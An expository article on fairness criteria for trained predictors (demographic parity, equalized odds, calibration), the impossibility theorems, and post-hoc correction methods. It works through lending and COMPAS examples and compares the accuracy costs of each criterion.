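# Correcting a trained predictor for subgroup disparities, and what non-discrimination costs in accuracy

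## What makes a predictor non-discriminatory, and what can be changed after training?

In machine learning, a predictor is a rule that uses the known facts about a case to predict an unknown one. Lenders use predictors to estimate who will repay, hospitals to estimate who has a disease, and some American courts to estimate who will commit another crime. A predictor can be accurate on average and still make far more errors for one sex, race or age group than for another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies such gaps, have proposed criteria for a fair predictor, proved that several of them conflict, and devised hundreds of methods for correcting predictors. Many of these methods start from an already trained model, which saves the expense of training it again. Corrections usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Part of that loss is due to the data, and no method can avoid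 it. The rest depends on which method the developer picks.

### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay. The features are what the lender can see about an applicant, such as income and credit history. The outcome is whether the applicant repays, and repayment counts here as the positive outcome. Some work on credit instead labels default "positive", which swaps the meaning of the error rates. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that this often confuses people.

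The lender trains a model on past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of repayment, and the lender approves applicants who score above a threshold. The best threshold depends on the loss, meaning the cost assigned to each kind of mistake. If refusing someone who would repay costs as much as lending to someone who wouldn't, the best threshold is 0.5. If the bad loan costs one and a half times as much, the best threshold is 0.6, which is the one this lender uses.

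The predictor must not discriminate on the basis of the protected attribute, which here is age, with applicants divided into older and younger. Deleting the attribute from the features seldom helps, because the predictor can infer it from other features. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) lists education, driving and housing history, and languages spoken among the features that could stand in for race or gender in a loan decision.

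Suppose the lender tests its model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each group, and the model gives only two scores. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 (approve), repaid | 48 | 16 |
| Score 0.8 (approve), defaulted | 12 | 4 |
| Score 0.3 (refuse), repaid | 12 | 24 |
| Score 0.3 (refuse), defaulted | 28 | 56 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose actual outcome is positive. It is 60% for the older borrowers and 40% for the younger ones. The true positive rate is the share of actual repayers whom the model approves, which is 48 of 60 (80%) for the older borrowers and 16 of 40 (40%) for the younger ones. The false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom the model approves, which is 12 of 40 (30%) for the older borrowers and 4 of 60 (about 7%) for the younger ones.

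### The criteria

Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The lender approves 60% of older borrowers and 20% of younger ones, so it doesn't satisfy demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this criterion. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And when base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a predictor that is always right.

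Their alternative is to compare people who have the same outcome. Equal opportunity holds when every group has the same true positive rate, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds adds that every group must have the same false positive rate too. Formally, the prediction $\hat{Y}$ must be independent of the protected attribute $A$ once the outcome $Y$ is known:

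$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

This is what Woodworth and colleagues mean by "non-discriminatory". It lets the lender approve more people in one group, provided that group repays more often, and a perfect predictor always satisfies it. The model in the table fails both criteria because its true positive rates for the two groups are 80% and 40%.

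Calibration within groups requires each score to equal the fraction of positive cases among the members of any group who receive it. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that if 100 people in a group score 0.6, then 60 of them should be positive cases. The lender's model meets this condition. At a score of 0.8, 48 of 60 older and 16 of 20 younger borrowers repaid, which is 80% in both groups. At 0.3, 12 of 40 older and 24 of 80 younger borrowers repaid, which is 30% in both groups.

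So a lender could truthfully say this model is calibrated, while a rejected younger applicant could truthfully complain that reliable people her age get loans half as often as reliable older people. This combination is common. A score that uses all the available information is calibrated within every group, but it generally fails equalized odds when base rates differ. *Classification* shows that a standard model trained on US census data is nearly calibrated by race and by sex with no special effort.

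Some critics see this as an argument against equalized odds, because enforcing it makes the predictor worse for some group than it could have been. Defenders answer that error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that a lender who has to report these rates has a reason to collect better data. Both points seem right to me, but neither helps if the recorded outcome is a poor measure.

 

In the Federal Reserve credit data that *Classification* analyses, for instance, a single account 90 days overdue is enough to count against a borrower.

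### Why calibration and equal error rates collide

The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Both findings were correct, and two proofs soon explained why.

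Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that actual positives have the same average score in both groups, and that actual negatives do too.

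The lender's numbers show why. A calibrated score averages out to the base rate, so older borrowers must average 0.6 and younger ones 0.4. Let $a$ be the average score of repayers and $b$ that of defaulters, the same in both groups. Then

$$0.6a + 0.4b = 0.6, \qquad 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.4.$$

Subtracting gives $0.2(a-b) = 0.2$, so $a - b = 1$. Because scores run from 0 to 1, every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0.

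Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the matching result for yes-or-no decisions. Write $p$ for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive predictions that turn out right. Then, in any group,

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

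In both of the lender's groups, 80% of approved borrowers repay, so there is one default for every four loans repaid. Suppose the lender keeps that ratio and raises the younger group's true positive rate to 80%, to match the older group's. It now approves 32 younger borrowers who repay and 8 who default. Since 60 younger borrowers would default if given a loan, the group's false positive rate is 13%, compared with 30% for the older group. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova studied, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so error rates had to differ between the groups wherever the high-risk label was equally reliable for both.

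Kleinberg and colleagues showed that their conditions can hold approximately only when the data are close to one of the two special cases. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting criteria at once. These results are compatible because tolerating a small gap can relax the requirements considerably. If the lender lets the average scores differ by up to 0.1 between groups, the algebra above requires $a - b$ to be only 0.5 in the younger group, instead of 1. A given tolerance relaxes the requirement more when the groups' base rates are closer.

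The theorem can also be avoided, because it applies to a single output and a lender has two, a score and a decision, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) point out in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. Suppose the lender deliberately blurs its score, so that it approves 24 older repayers with 6 defaulters, and 16 younger repayers with 9 defaulters. The true positive rate is then 40% and the false positive rate 15% in both groups. Give approved borrowers scores of 0.8 (older) and 0.64 (younger), and refused ones 0.51 and 0.32. These scores are calibrated, and a single threshold of 0.6 produces equalized odds. The drawbacks are that the score is less informative and that approved borrowers still repay at different rates in the two groups.

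Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. A group with base rate $p$ has an approval rate of $p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$, so if two groups share both error rates but have different base rates, their approval rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which a classifier preselects 30% of good and 30% of bad applicants in both groups. The classifier meets both criteria but does no better than random selection.

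### Where a correction can act

A developer can reduce subgroup disparities by changing the data, the training, or the predictor's outputs. A survey cited in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) counted 123 methods that change the data, 212 that change training and 56 that change outputs.

Changing the data can mean giving some subgroups more weight, resampling them, or rewriting features so that they no longer reveal the group. Any learning algorithm can then use the changed data, but Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that such changes can destroy legitimate predictive patterns. Changing the training usually means adding a fairness constraint or a penalty to the loss. Ferrara says this gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness but ties the method to a particular kind of model. Changing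 the outputs typically means setting a different threshold for each group, sometimes with a random element.

People use "post hoc" for more than the last of these. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a chapter of Hilde Weerts's online textbook, counts adjustments to a model's learned parameters as post-processing, and notes that resampling fits more than one of the usual categories. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, coined "intra-processing" for methods that take a trained network and change its weights. Last-layer retraining is one such method. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes it as training a network normally, then replacing its final layer with a new one fitted to held-out data. In the original version, that data includes an equal amount from each group.

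A post-hoc correction, in the strict sense, changes a trained model's outputs using only those outputs and the protected attribute, so the model does not need refitting. Subgroup rebalancing changes the weight or share of subgroups in the data, and a developer then refits the model, or its last layer, on that data.

| Correction | Needed to set it up | Needed for each new case | What gets refitted |
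|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc correction | Scores, outcomes and group membership for a sample | Score and group membership | Nothing |
| Rebalancing, last layer | Model weights; features, outcomes and subgroup labels for a held-out sample | Features | Last layer |
| Rebalancing, whole model | Training data with subgroup labels; the training pipeline | Features | Whole model |
| Constraint during training | Training data with group membership; the training pipeline | Features, sometimes group membership | Whole model |

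A lender that buys its scores from an outside company can therefore use only the method in the top row. That method also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides and to hold the groups to different thresholds, which is the usual objection to the method.

### Two kinds of cost

The necessary accuracy loss is the gap in accuracy between the best predictor and the best non-discriminatory predictor. The avoidable accuracy loss is the further accuracy lost when a method fails to find the best non-discriminatory predictor. If the best predictor were right 78% of the time, the best non-discriminatory one 72%, and the lender's corrected model 65%, the necessary loss would be 6 percentage points and the avoidable loss 7.

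Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction, calling the limit set by the data distribution "aleatoric" discrimination and the gap between a model and that limit "epistemic" discrimination. They define the limit by the best that any classifier could do with unlimited data and computing power. Without a fairness constraint, that is the Bayes optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss given the features. Woodworth and colleagues also compare against a narrower standard, the best non-discriminatory predictor within a hypothesis class (the set of predictors that a learning method may choose from). A loss that no predictor in a narrow class can avoid may disappear if the lender uses a richer class.

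## How are a trained model's outputs corrected, and what must equality cost?

The standard way to correct a trained model without retraining it is an algorithm that Hardt and colleagues published with their definitions of equal opportunity and equalized odds. The algorithm produces what they call a derived predictor, a rule that depends only on the model's output, the person's group and, in some cases, random chance. Of all the derived predictors that meet the chosen criterion, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

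### Correcting a yes-or-no answer

Take a model that gives only approvals and refusals. All a derived predictor can do is keep or reverse each answer, with some probability that may differ between groups. So for group $a$ the developer chooses two numbers, the probability $k_a$ of keeping an approval and the probability $o_a$ of overturning a refusal. With two groups that makes four numbers. If the model's original rates in the group are $\mathrm{FPR}_a$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_a$, the new ones are

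$$\mathrm{FPR}'_a = k_a\,\mathrm{FPR}_a + o_a(1-\mathrm{FPR}_a), \qquad \mathrm{TPR}'_a = k_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a + o_a(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a).$$

On a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, the pairs of rates each group can reach form a four-sided region. Its corners correspond to refusing everyone at (0, 0), approving everyone at (1, 1), keeping the model's answers, and reversing them all. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie in both regions, while equal opportunity requires only that their true positive rates match. The expected loss and each constraint are weighted sums of four probabilities, the chance of approval for each combination of group and model answer. Minimizing the loss is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves almost instantly.

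Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each are actual positives. The model has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in group 0, and rates of 0.3 and 0.6 in group 1. It misclassifies 20% of group 0 and 35% of group 1, or 27.5% overall.

Group 1 can't reach (0.2, 0.8), because no amount of coin flipping adds information about who is a true positive. Group 0 can reach (0.3, 0.6), because it is always possible to make good predictions worse. The equations

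$$0.2k + 0.8o = 0.3, \qquad 0.8k + 0.2o = 0.6$$

give $k = 0.7$ and $o = 0.2$. The corrected predictor therefore keeps 70% of group 0's approvals, overturns 20% of its refusals, and leaves group 1 alone. In a group 0 of 1,000 people, that means withdrawing 150 approvals by lot, 120 of them from actual positives, and handing out 100 new ones, 80 of them to actual negatives. Mistakes in the group rise from 200 to 350. Total error is now 35%, and no derived predictor with equalized odds can beat that here, because 35% is the best anyone can do for group 1 with this model.

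Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less. To reach a common true positive rate of 0.6, group 0 has to lose only a quarter of its approvals, which also lowers its false positive rate to 0.15.

| Rule | Group 0: FPR, TPR | Group 1: FPR, TPR | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.60 | 20% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Equalized odds | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.60 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
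| Equal opportunity, TPR 0.6 | 0.15, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.60 | 27.5% | 35% | 31.25% |
| Equal opportunity, TPR 0.8 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.80 | 20% | 42.5% | 31.25% |

The last two rows have the same total error, as does every common true positive rate between 0.6 and 0.8, so the linear programme could return any of them. But at 0.6 all the extra mistakes fall on group 0, and at 0.8 they all fall on group 1, half of whose refusals the developer has overturned at random. Someone has to choose the rate deliberately, because otherwise it will depend on how the software happens to break ties.

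The loss in accuracy also depends on group size. If group 1 is only 5% of the population, the original model is wrong 20.75% of the time. Equalized odds still raises the error rate to 35% for everyone, a loss of more than 14 percentage points, while equal opportunity at a rate of 0.8 loses less than half a point. Hardt and colleagues regard the loss under equalized odds as an incentive for a company that must satisfy it to predict well for a small group, since the loss doesn't shrink with the group.

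### Correcting a score

Most models produce a score, which carries more information than a yes or a no, so a correction that uses the score can lose less accuracy. Within a group, each threshold on the score gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and lowering the threshold traces the ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A better score has a curve closer to the top left corner, where every positive gets a yes and every negative gets a no.

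A single threshold usually puts the groups at different points on their ROC curves. Separate thresholds let the developer move each group along its own curve, but equalized odds requires the groups to be at exactly the same point, and the curves may cross only at a bad point or not at all. The developer can get around this by randomising some decisions. For each group, the developer picks two thresholds, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and flips a weighted coin for anyone in between. This reaches any point on a straight line between two points of the curve, and further coin flips reach any point between that line and the diagonal, where predictions are no better than chance.

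Each group can reach only the points on or under its ROC curve, after straight lines fill in any dents. A point that all groups can reach must therefore lie on or under the lowest curve, so the ROC curve of the best equalized odds predictor follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each false positive rate. The developer then searches along that curve for the point with the smallest loss. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and if the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold per group achieves that without randomization.

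For example, the lender in the previous section has a model that gives scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and a bad loan costs it one and a half times as much as turning away a good borrower. The older group's curve is lower until the two cross at a false positive rate of 17.6% and a true positive rate of 47.1%, and the younger group's is lower after that. The crossing point is also the cheapest for this lender. To reach it, the lender approves a random 59% of the older applicants who score 0.8, every younger applicant who scores 0.8, and 12% of the younger applicants who score 0.3. The cost of its mistakes on the 200 cases rises from the equivalent of 60 good borrowers turned away to the equivalent of 79.

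If a coin flip denies a loan to an older applicant with a score of 0.8 while a younger applicant with a score of 0.3 gets one, the older applicant might reasonably ask why. Equalized odds can't justify the decision to her because it only constrains group averages.

### Allowing a gap

Few rules demand exact equality. American employment regulators, for example, use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, wrote the correction as a linear programme with a tolerance $\alpha$, the largest difference in rates that the developer will accept. The method handles demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and it works with more than two groups and more than two possible answers. For each possible answer, the corrected predictor takes the estimated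 risk of being wrong and adds an amount that depends on the person's group. It then gives the answer with the smallest total. Solving the programme gives these amounts.

If both rates in the two-group example may differ by up to 0.1, group 1 stays where it is and group 0 needs to move only to (0.2, 0.7). Total error is then 30%, so the correction adds 2.5 percentage points of error instead of 7.5. Closing the first half of the original 0.2 gap in true positive rates adds 2.5 points, and closing the second half adds another 5.

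This pattern is general. In *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), which appeared in 2018 as *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson proved that the cost is a convex function of the required level of fairness, for a family of criteria that includes the difference in approval rates. Each further step of the same size towards equality therefore costs at least as much as the one before. Xian and Zhao give a separate reason why the cost rises steeply near equality. When the tolerance is small, the corrected predictor is more sensitive to errors in the estimated risks, so an imperfect model loses more accuracy than the unavoidable amount.

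### When the group label is missing at decision time

All of this assumes that the developer knows each person's group when making the decision and is allowed to use it. Often neither is true. Many applicants don't want to disclose their ethnicity, and the US Supreme Court has barred the use of race in college admissions.

Menon and Williamson worked out the best rule for this case. Write $p(x)$ for the chance that a person with features $x$ is an actual positive, $g(x)$ for the chance that the person belongs to group 1, and $c$ for the ordinary threshold. For demographic parity, the best rule says yes when

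$$p(x) - c - \lambda\,\bigl(g(x) - \bar{c}\bigr) > 0,$$

where $\bar{c}$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule pushes towards equality. If $\lambda$ is positive, the more a person's features resemble those of group 1, the higher the bar. When the group is known, $g(x)$ is either 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to one fixed threshold per group. For equal opportunity the adjustment multiplies $p(x)$ instead of adding to it, and $g(x)$ describes only actual positives. In practice a developer can fit one model for the outcome and another for the group, then turn $\lambda$ up or down without refitting either. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives corrections of the same type for several protected attributes at once.

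The rule relies on a guess about each person's group, and a poor guess lowers accuracy. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, compared predictors that see the group with predictors that don't, under equal opportunity. Their version of $\lambda$ is also the extra error from tightening the permitted gap $\alpha$ by one unit. If the predictor sees the group, $\lambda$ stays below a fixed constant however small $\alpha$ becomes. If it doesn't, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$ for some populations. When the features reveal little about group membership, the developer has to change many decisions to move the group averages slightly. Hou and Zhang conclude that a very strict requirement can leave a group-blind predictor with no useful accuracy.

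Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, took a more flexible approach. They leave the trained model as it is and add a small correction that depends on all the features:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x) = f_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

They fit $T$ by minimising the difference between the corrected and original outputs plus a penalty for disparity between groups. Fitting $T$ requires group labels for some of the training data, but applying it requires none. The penalty can come from almost any method that normally applies one during training. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues proved that correcting the outputs afterwards has exactly the same solution as training the model with the penalty from the start. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in their experiments the two approaches reached similar trade-offs, even with a linear $T$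 on top of a three-layer network.

FRAPPÉ is also fast. On Adult, a dataset from US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, two methods that retrain the model took 85 and 113 minutes to trace the full trade-off. The FRAPPÉ versions took 12 and 15 minutes, including the time to train the base model. Ţifrea and colleagues also found that, on Adult, COMPAS and two education datasets, FRAPPÉ could cut the average equalized odds gap by 32% to 53% relative to the strongest earlier method for correcting outputs, while raising prediction error by no more than 2%. When only a small part of the training data had group labels, full retraining did hardly better than replacing some predictions at random with the favourable answer, while FRAPPÉ kept its accuracy.

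FRAPPÉ uses the features again, so it is not a derived predictor or, strictly speaking, a post-hoc correction. A lender that buys only scores from an outside company can't use it. On the Adult dataset, where the protected attribute was sex, the correction term tracked features such as marital status and relationship, even among people of the same sex. These features help predict income, which is presumably why the method does well, but a lender might not want to defend using them.

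### What any method must give up

Hardt and colleagues proved that no equalized odds predictor has lower loss than the best one obtained by correcting a Bayes optimal score. The part of the loss that no method can avoid under this criterion therefore depends on the groups' ROC curves for that score.

Equalized odds doesn't reduce a perfect predictor's accuracy, because all the curves then pass through the top left corner. Demographic parity does reduce it when base rates differ. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the lender would have to make at least 20 mistakes on its 200 cases.

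Better prediction can increase the accuracy lost to equalized odds. In the two-group example, suppose the model becomes perfect for group 0 and doesn't change for group 1. Error without a correction falls to 17.5%, but error under equalized odds stays at 35%, so the accuracy lost to the correction rises from 7.5 points to 17.5. The corrected error falls only if the model improves for the group with the lowest curve.

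For criteria that equalise a single rate, the best predictor has a simpler form. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies judges deciding which defendants to detain before trial. It treats each detention as doing as much harm as $c$ violent crimes, where $c$ is fixed, so detaining a person is worthwhile exactly when their risk of violent crime exceeds $c$. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is a single threshold at $c$ for everyone. Under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates, the best rule has a different threshold for each group.

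When false positive rates must be equal, a swapping argument proves that the best rule is a risk threshold within each group. Suppose a rule detains some people in a group at 10% risk while releasing others in the same group at 50% risk. Releasing 50 of the low-risk people frees 45 who would not have committed a violent crime. The judge can then detain 90 of the high-risk people, 45 of whom would not have committed one either. The false positive rate is unchanged, but the rule now stops 45 would-be offenders instead of 5. Such a swap is possible whenever a rule is not a threshold within each group. The argument also works if the policy allows false positive rates to differ by a set amount. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues obtained the matching result for equal opportunity, where the best predictor is again the Bayes classifier with a threshold that depends on the group.

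Corbett-Davies and colleagues then estimated how much equalising rates across races would increase violent crime, using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS data. They fitted their own risk model and fixed the share detained at 30%. A single threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% and 14%. Equalising detention rates raised estimated violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and equalising false positive rates raised it by 7%. These figures estimate the unavoidable increase only to the extent that the model's risk scores match the true risks. The data recorded few features per defendant, so a better model was probably possible.

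They also showed that disparities can arise even when base rates are equal. They simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end, and a single threshold produced different detention and false positive rates. Base rates are also equal in the two-group example, where half of each group are actual positives, yet equality requires a large loss of accuracy.

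How large the cost is depends on whom the correction affects. Menon and Williamson showed that it can be written as an average over the whole population:

$$\text{cost} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|p(X) - c| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the correction reverses the decision on } X\}\,\bigr].$$

Reversing a decision on someone right at the threshold adds no expected loss, because either decision has the same expected loss there. The added loss grows with the person's distance from the threshold. The lender's correction refuses about 25 older applicants whose chance of repaying is 0.2 above the threshold of 0.6, and approves about 9 younger ones who are 0.3 below it. Weighting each reversal by its distance from the threshold gives a total of 7.8. In the lender's units, that equals 19 good borrowers turned away, which is the rise in its loss from 60 to 79. Menon and Williamson also found that when the features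 that predict the outcome carry little information about the group, an equality requirement adds no loss until it reaches a certain level of strictness.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended the threshold results to any permitted gap and to a much wider range of criteria, including ones that weigh how much a decision helps or harms the person. In every case the best trade-offs come from a fixed threshold in each group. These trade-offs depend only on how the true probabilities are distributed within each group, so a developer or a regulator could estimate them without building the best predictor. The result covers only criteria based on a single rate. It excludes equalized odds, for which fixed thresholds are often not enough and some decisions must be randomized.

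Wilms and Heitz found that in some cases the best rule accepts the people *below* a threshold. In their example, a treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy. If the policy must make the average benefit nearly equal across groups, the best rule for one group can favour patients who are less likely to be ill, which meets the criterion but would be hard for a doctor to justify. They also tested a method that builds fairness in during training and is never given the protected attribute. On Adult, it had in effect learned a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other, though less sharp than the optimal pair. They note that if the law treats explicit group thresholds as discriminatory, it isn't clear why a model that reaches the same decisions indirectly should be legal. This is one method on one dataset, but there is reason to expect the same elsewhere, because any method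 that gets close to the best trade-off has to behave roughly like the best rule.

### The price in credit scoring

Hardt and colleagues tried their corrections on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, the Federal Reserve data from the previous section. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. A common cutoff for prime loans, a score of 620, corresponds to an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account, so they assumed a lender that breaks even at that probability. For that lender, approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a good borrower. They calculated the lender's profit under five rules.

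| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind (one threshold for all) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs this lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalized odds costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity, for the reason the two-group example showed. The score predicted default best for white borrowers, but an equalized odds lender can't use that extra accuracy, because it must be as inaccurate about every group as it is about the one it predicts worst. It also lends more cautiously, so borrowers in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

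The race-blind rule changed almost nothing, at almost no cost to the lender. It left Black borrowers who would not default much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed that order.

The percentages measure the cost of correcting one commercial credit score, which is not the Bayes optimal predictor. Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to cost less with a better score. The percentages also depend on the assumed break-even point and on the data's strict definition of default. According to Hardt and colleagues, an 18% chance of default under that definition corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on a new loan.

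### Identical numbers, different stories

Everything so far, including the necessary loss of accuracy, depends only on the joint distribution of the score, the group and the outcome. Hardt and colleagues built a pair of scenarios to show how much this distribution leaves out.

In both, the protected attribute $A$ is $+1$ for half the people and $-1$ for the other half, and the outcome $Y$ is $+1$ (repays) or $-1$ (defaults). About 88% of the $+1$ group repay, compared with 12% of the $-1$ group.

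In the first scenario the lender sees two features. One, such as the languages spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession, is a stand-in for the group and equals $A$. The other, such as the applicant's financial activity, is $Y$ plus random noise and is related to the group only through $Y$. The most accurate score adds the two. Equalized odds requires the lender to drop the stand-in and use only the financial activity, which most people would call removing a prejudice.

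In the second scenario the lender sees one feature, such as wealth, which differs between the groups. The chance of repaying depends on wealth alone, so wealth itself is the most accurate score. To achieve equalized odds, the lender has to subtract the group label $A$ from it, so a member of the $+1$ group needs two more units of wealth than a member of the other group to get the same loan. This looks much more like affirmative action, and people disagree about whether it is justified.

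Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that the outcome, the group, the best score and the corrected score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test based only on these variables can tell the scenarios apart. In each, the best predictor is wrong about 8% of the time and the best equalized odds predictor about 16% of the time. The additional 8 percentage points of error come from ignoring an applicant's ancestry in one scenario and from holding equally wealthy people to different standards in the other.

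The lender can't tell which scenario is true by looking at the features either. Wealth in the second scenario has the same distribution as the sum of the two features in the first, so a dataset could contain all three and be consistent with both scenarios. The lender would need to know what causes people to repay. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend treating a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate, and they don't regard passing or failing the test as proof.

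## When does correcting afterwards lose more accuracy than it has to?

Correcting a model after training loses no more accuracy than non-discrimination requires if the model's score is Bayes optimal, meaning it equals each person's true chance of being an actual positive given their features and group. Hardt and colleagues prove this, and their proof also shows where a correction can go wrong.

Suppose someone has built an excellent equalized odds predictor that uses all of an applicant's features. We can replace it with a rule that uses only the Bayes optimal score, the group and chance, which makes the new rule a derived predictor. For an older applicant who scores 0.8, the new rule picks a random person from the pool of older applicants who score 0.8 and gives her the original predictor's answer for that person. The new rule has the same true and false positive rates as the original. Everybody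 in the pool has an 80% chance of repaying, whatever their other features, so the original predictor can't pick out the repayers within the pool. If it approves 70% of the pool, it approves 70% of the pool's repayers and 70% of its defaulters, and so does the new rule.

The same argument applies to any criterion that depends only on the predictions, the groups and the outcomes. It fails when people in the same group get the same output from the model but have different chances of repaying, depending on their features. A predictor that uses the features can then identify which of them are more likely to repay, but a correction that uses only the output and the group can't.

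### A score that is nearly right

Real models only estimate the true probabilities, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from correcting an imperfect score. For each of the four combinations of group and outcome, the share of people who score above a given threshold can differ between the imperfect score and the Bayes optimal one. Let $d$ be the largest difference over all thresholds and combinations. If the loss from any one mistake is at most 1, the best correction of the imperfect score has an expected loss at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ above that of the best equalized odds predictor.

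The proof uses the ROC plot. Replacing one score with the other moves each group's point for a given threshold by at most $d$ along each axis, so by a distance of at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. If the best equalized odds predictor is at point $p$, each group can therefore get within $\sqrt{2}\,d$ of $p$ with the imperfect score. The two groups may end up at different points, but randomizing decisions lets each group reach any point on the lines from its own point to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is enough to give them a common point within $2d$ of $p$. The expected loss is a weighted sum of the two error rates, with weights of at most 1, so moving by $2d$ adds at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ to the loss.

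If $d$ is 0.01, the correction adds at most 2.8 percentage points of error. The condition is fairly mild, since two scores can disagree about many individuals and still have almost the same distribution in each group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) gives a bound for problems with more than two possible answers, where the extra loss comes from the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, the limited sample, and errors in the estimated frequencies.

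### An optimal classifier that no one can correct

Woodworth and colleagues found this reassurance unsatisfying because, in general, nobody can learn the Bayes optimal score from a finite amount of data, and many learning methods aren't designed to. They constructed a case in which the model is the most accurate classifier possible and the correction still ruins its accuracy.

In their example half of all people are actual positives. The protected attribute matches the outcome for a share $1-\varepsilon$ of people, and a legitimate feature matches it for a share $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is any number between 0 and 1/4. Among people with the same outcome, the feature and the attribute are unrelated. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attribute is right 90% of the time and the feature 80%. In lending terms, suppose the feature is whether an applicant has a good payment record. A thousand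 applicants then divide up like this:

| Group | Payment record | Repay | Default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Poor | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 0 | Good | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 0 | Poor | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

The most accurate classifier approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0, regardless of payment record. It approves group 1 applicants with poor records because 69% of them still repay. It makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%.

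Now suppose the lender tries to correct these answers to satisfy equalized odds. Everyone within a group has the same answer, so a derived predictor can only choose one approval probability for each group, and these two probabilities must be equal. Since half of all applicants repay, the corrected predictor is wrong 50% of the time, whichever probability the lender chooses.

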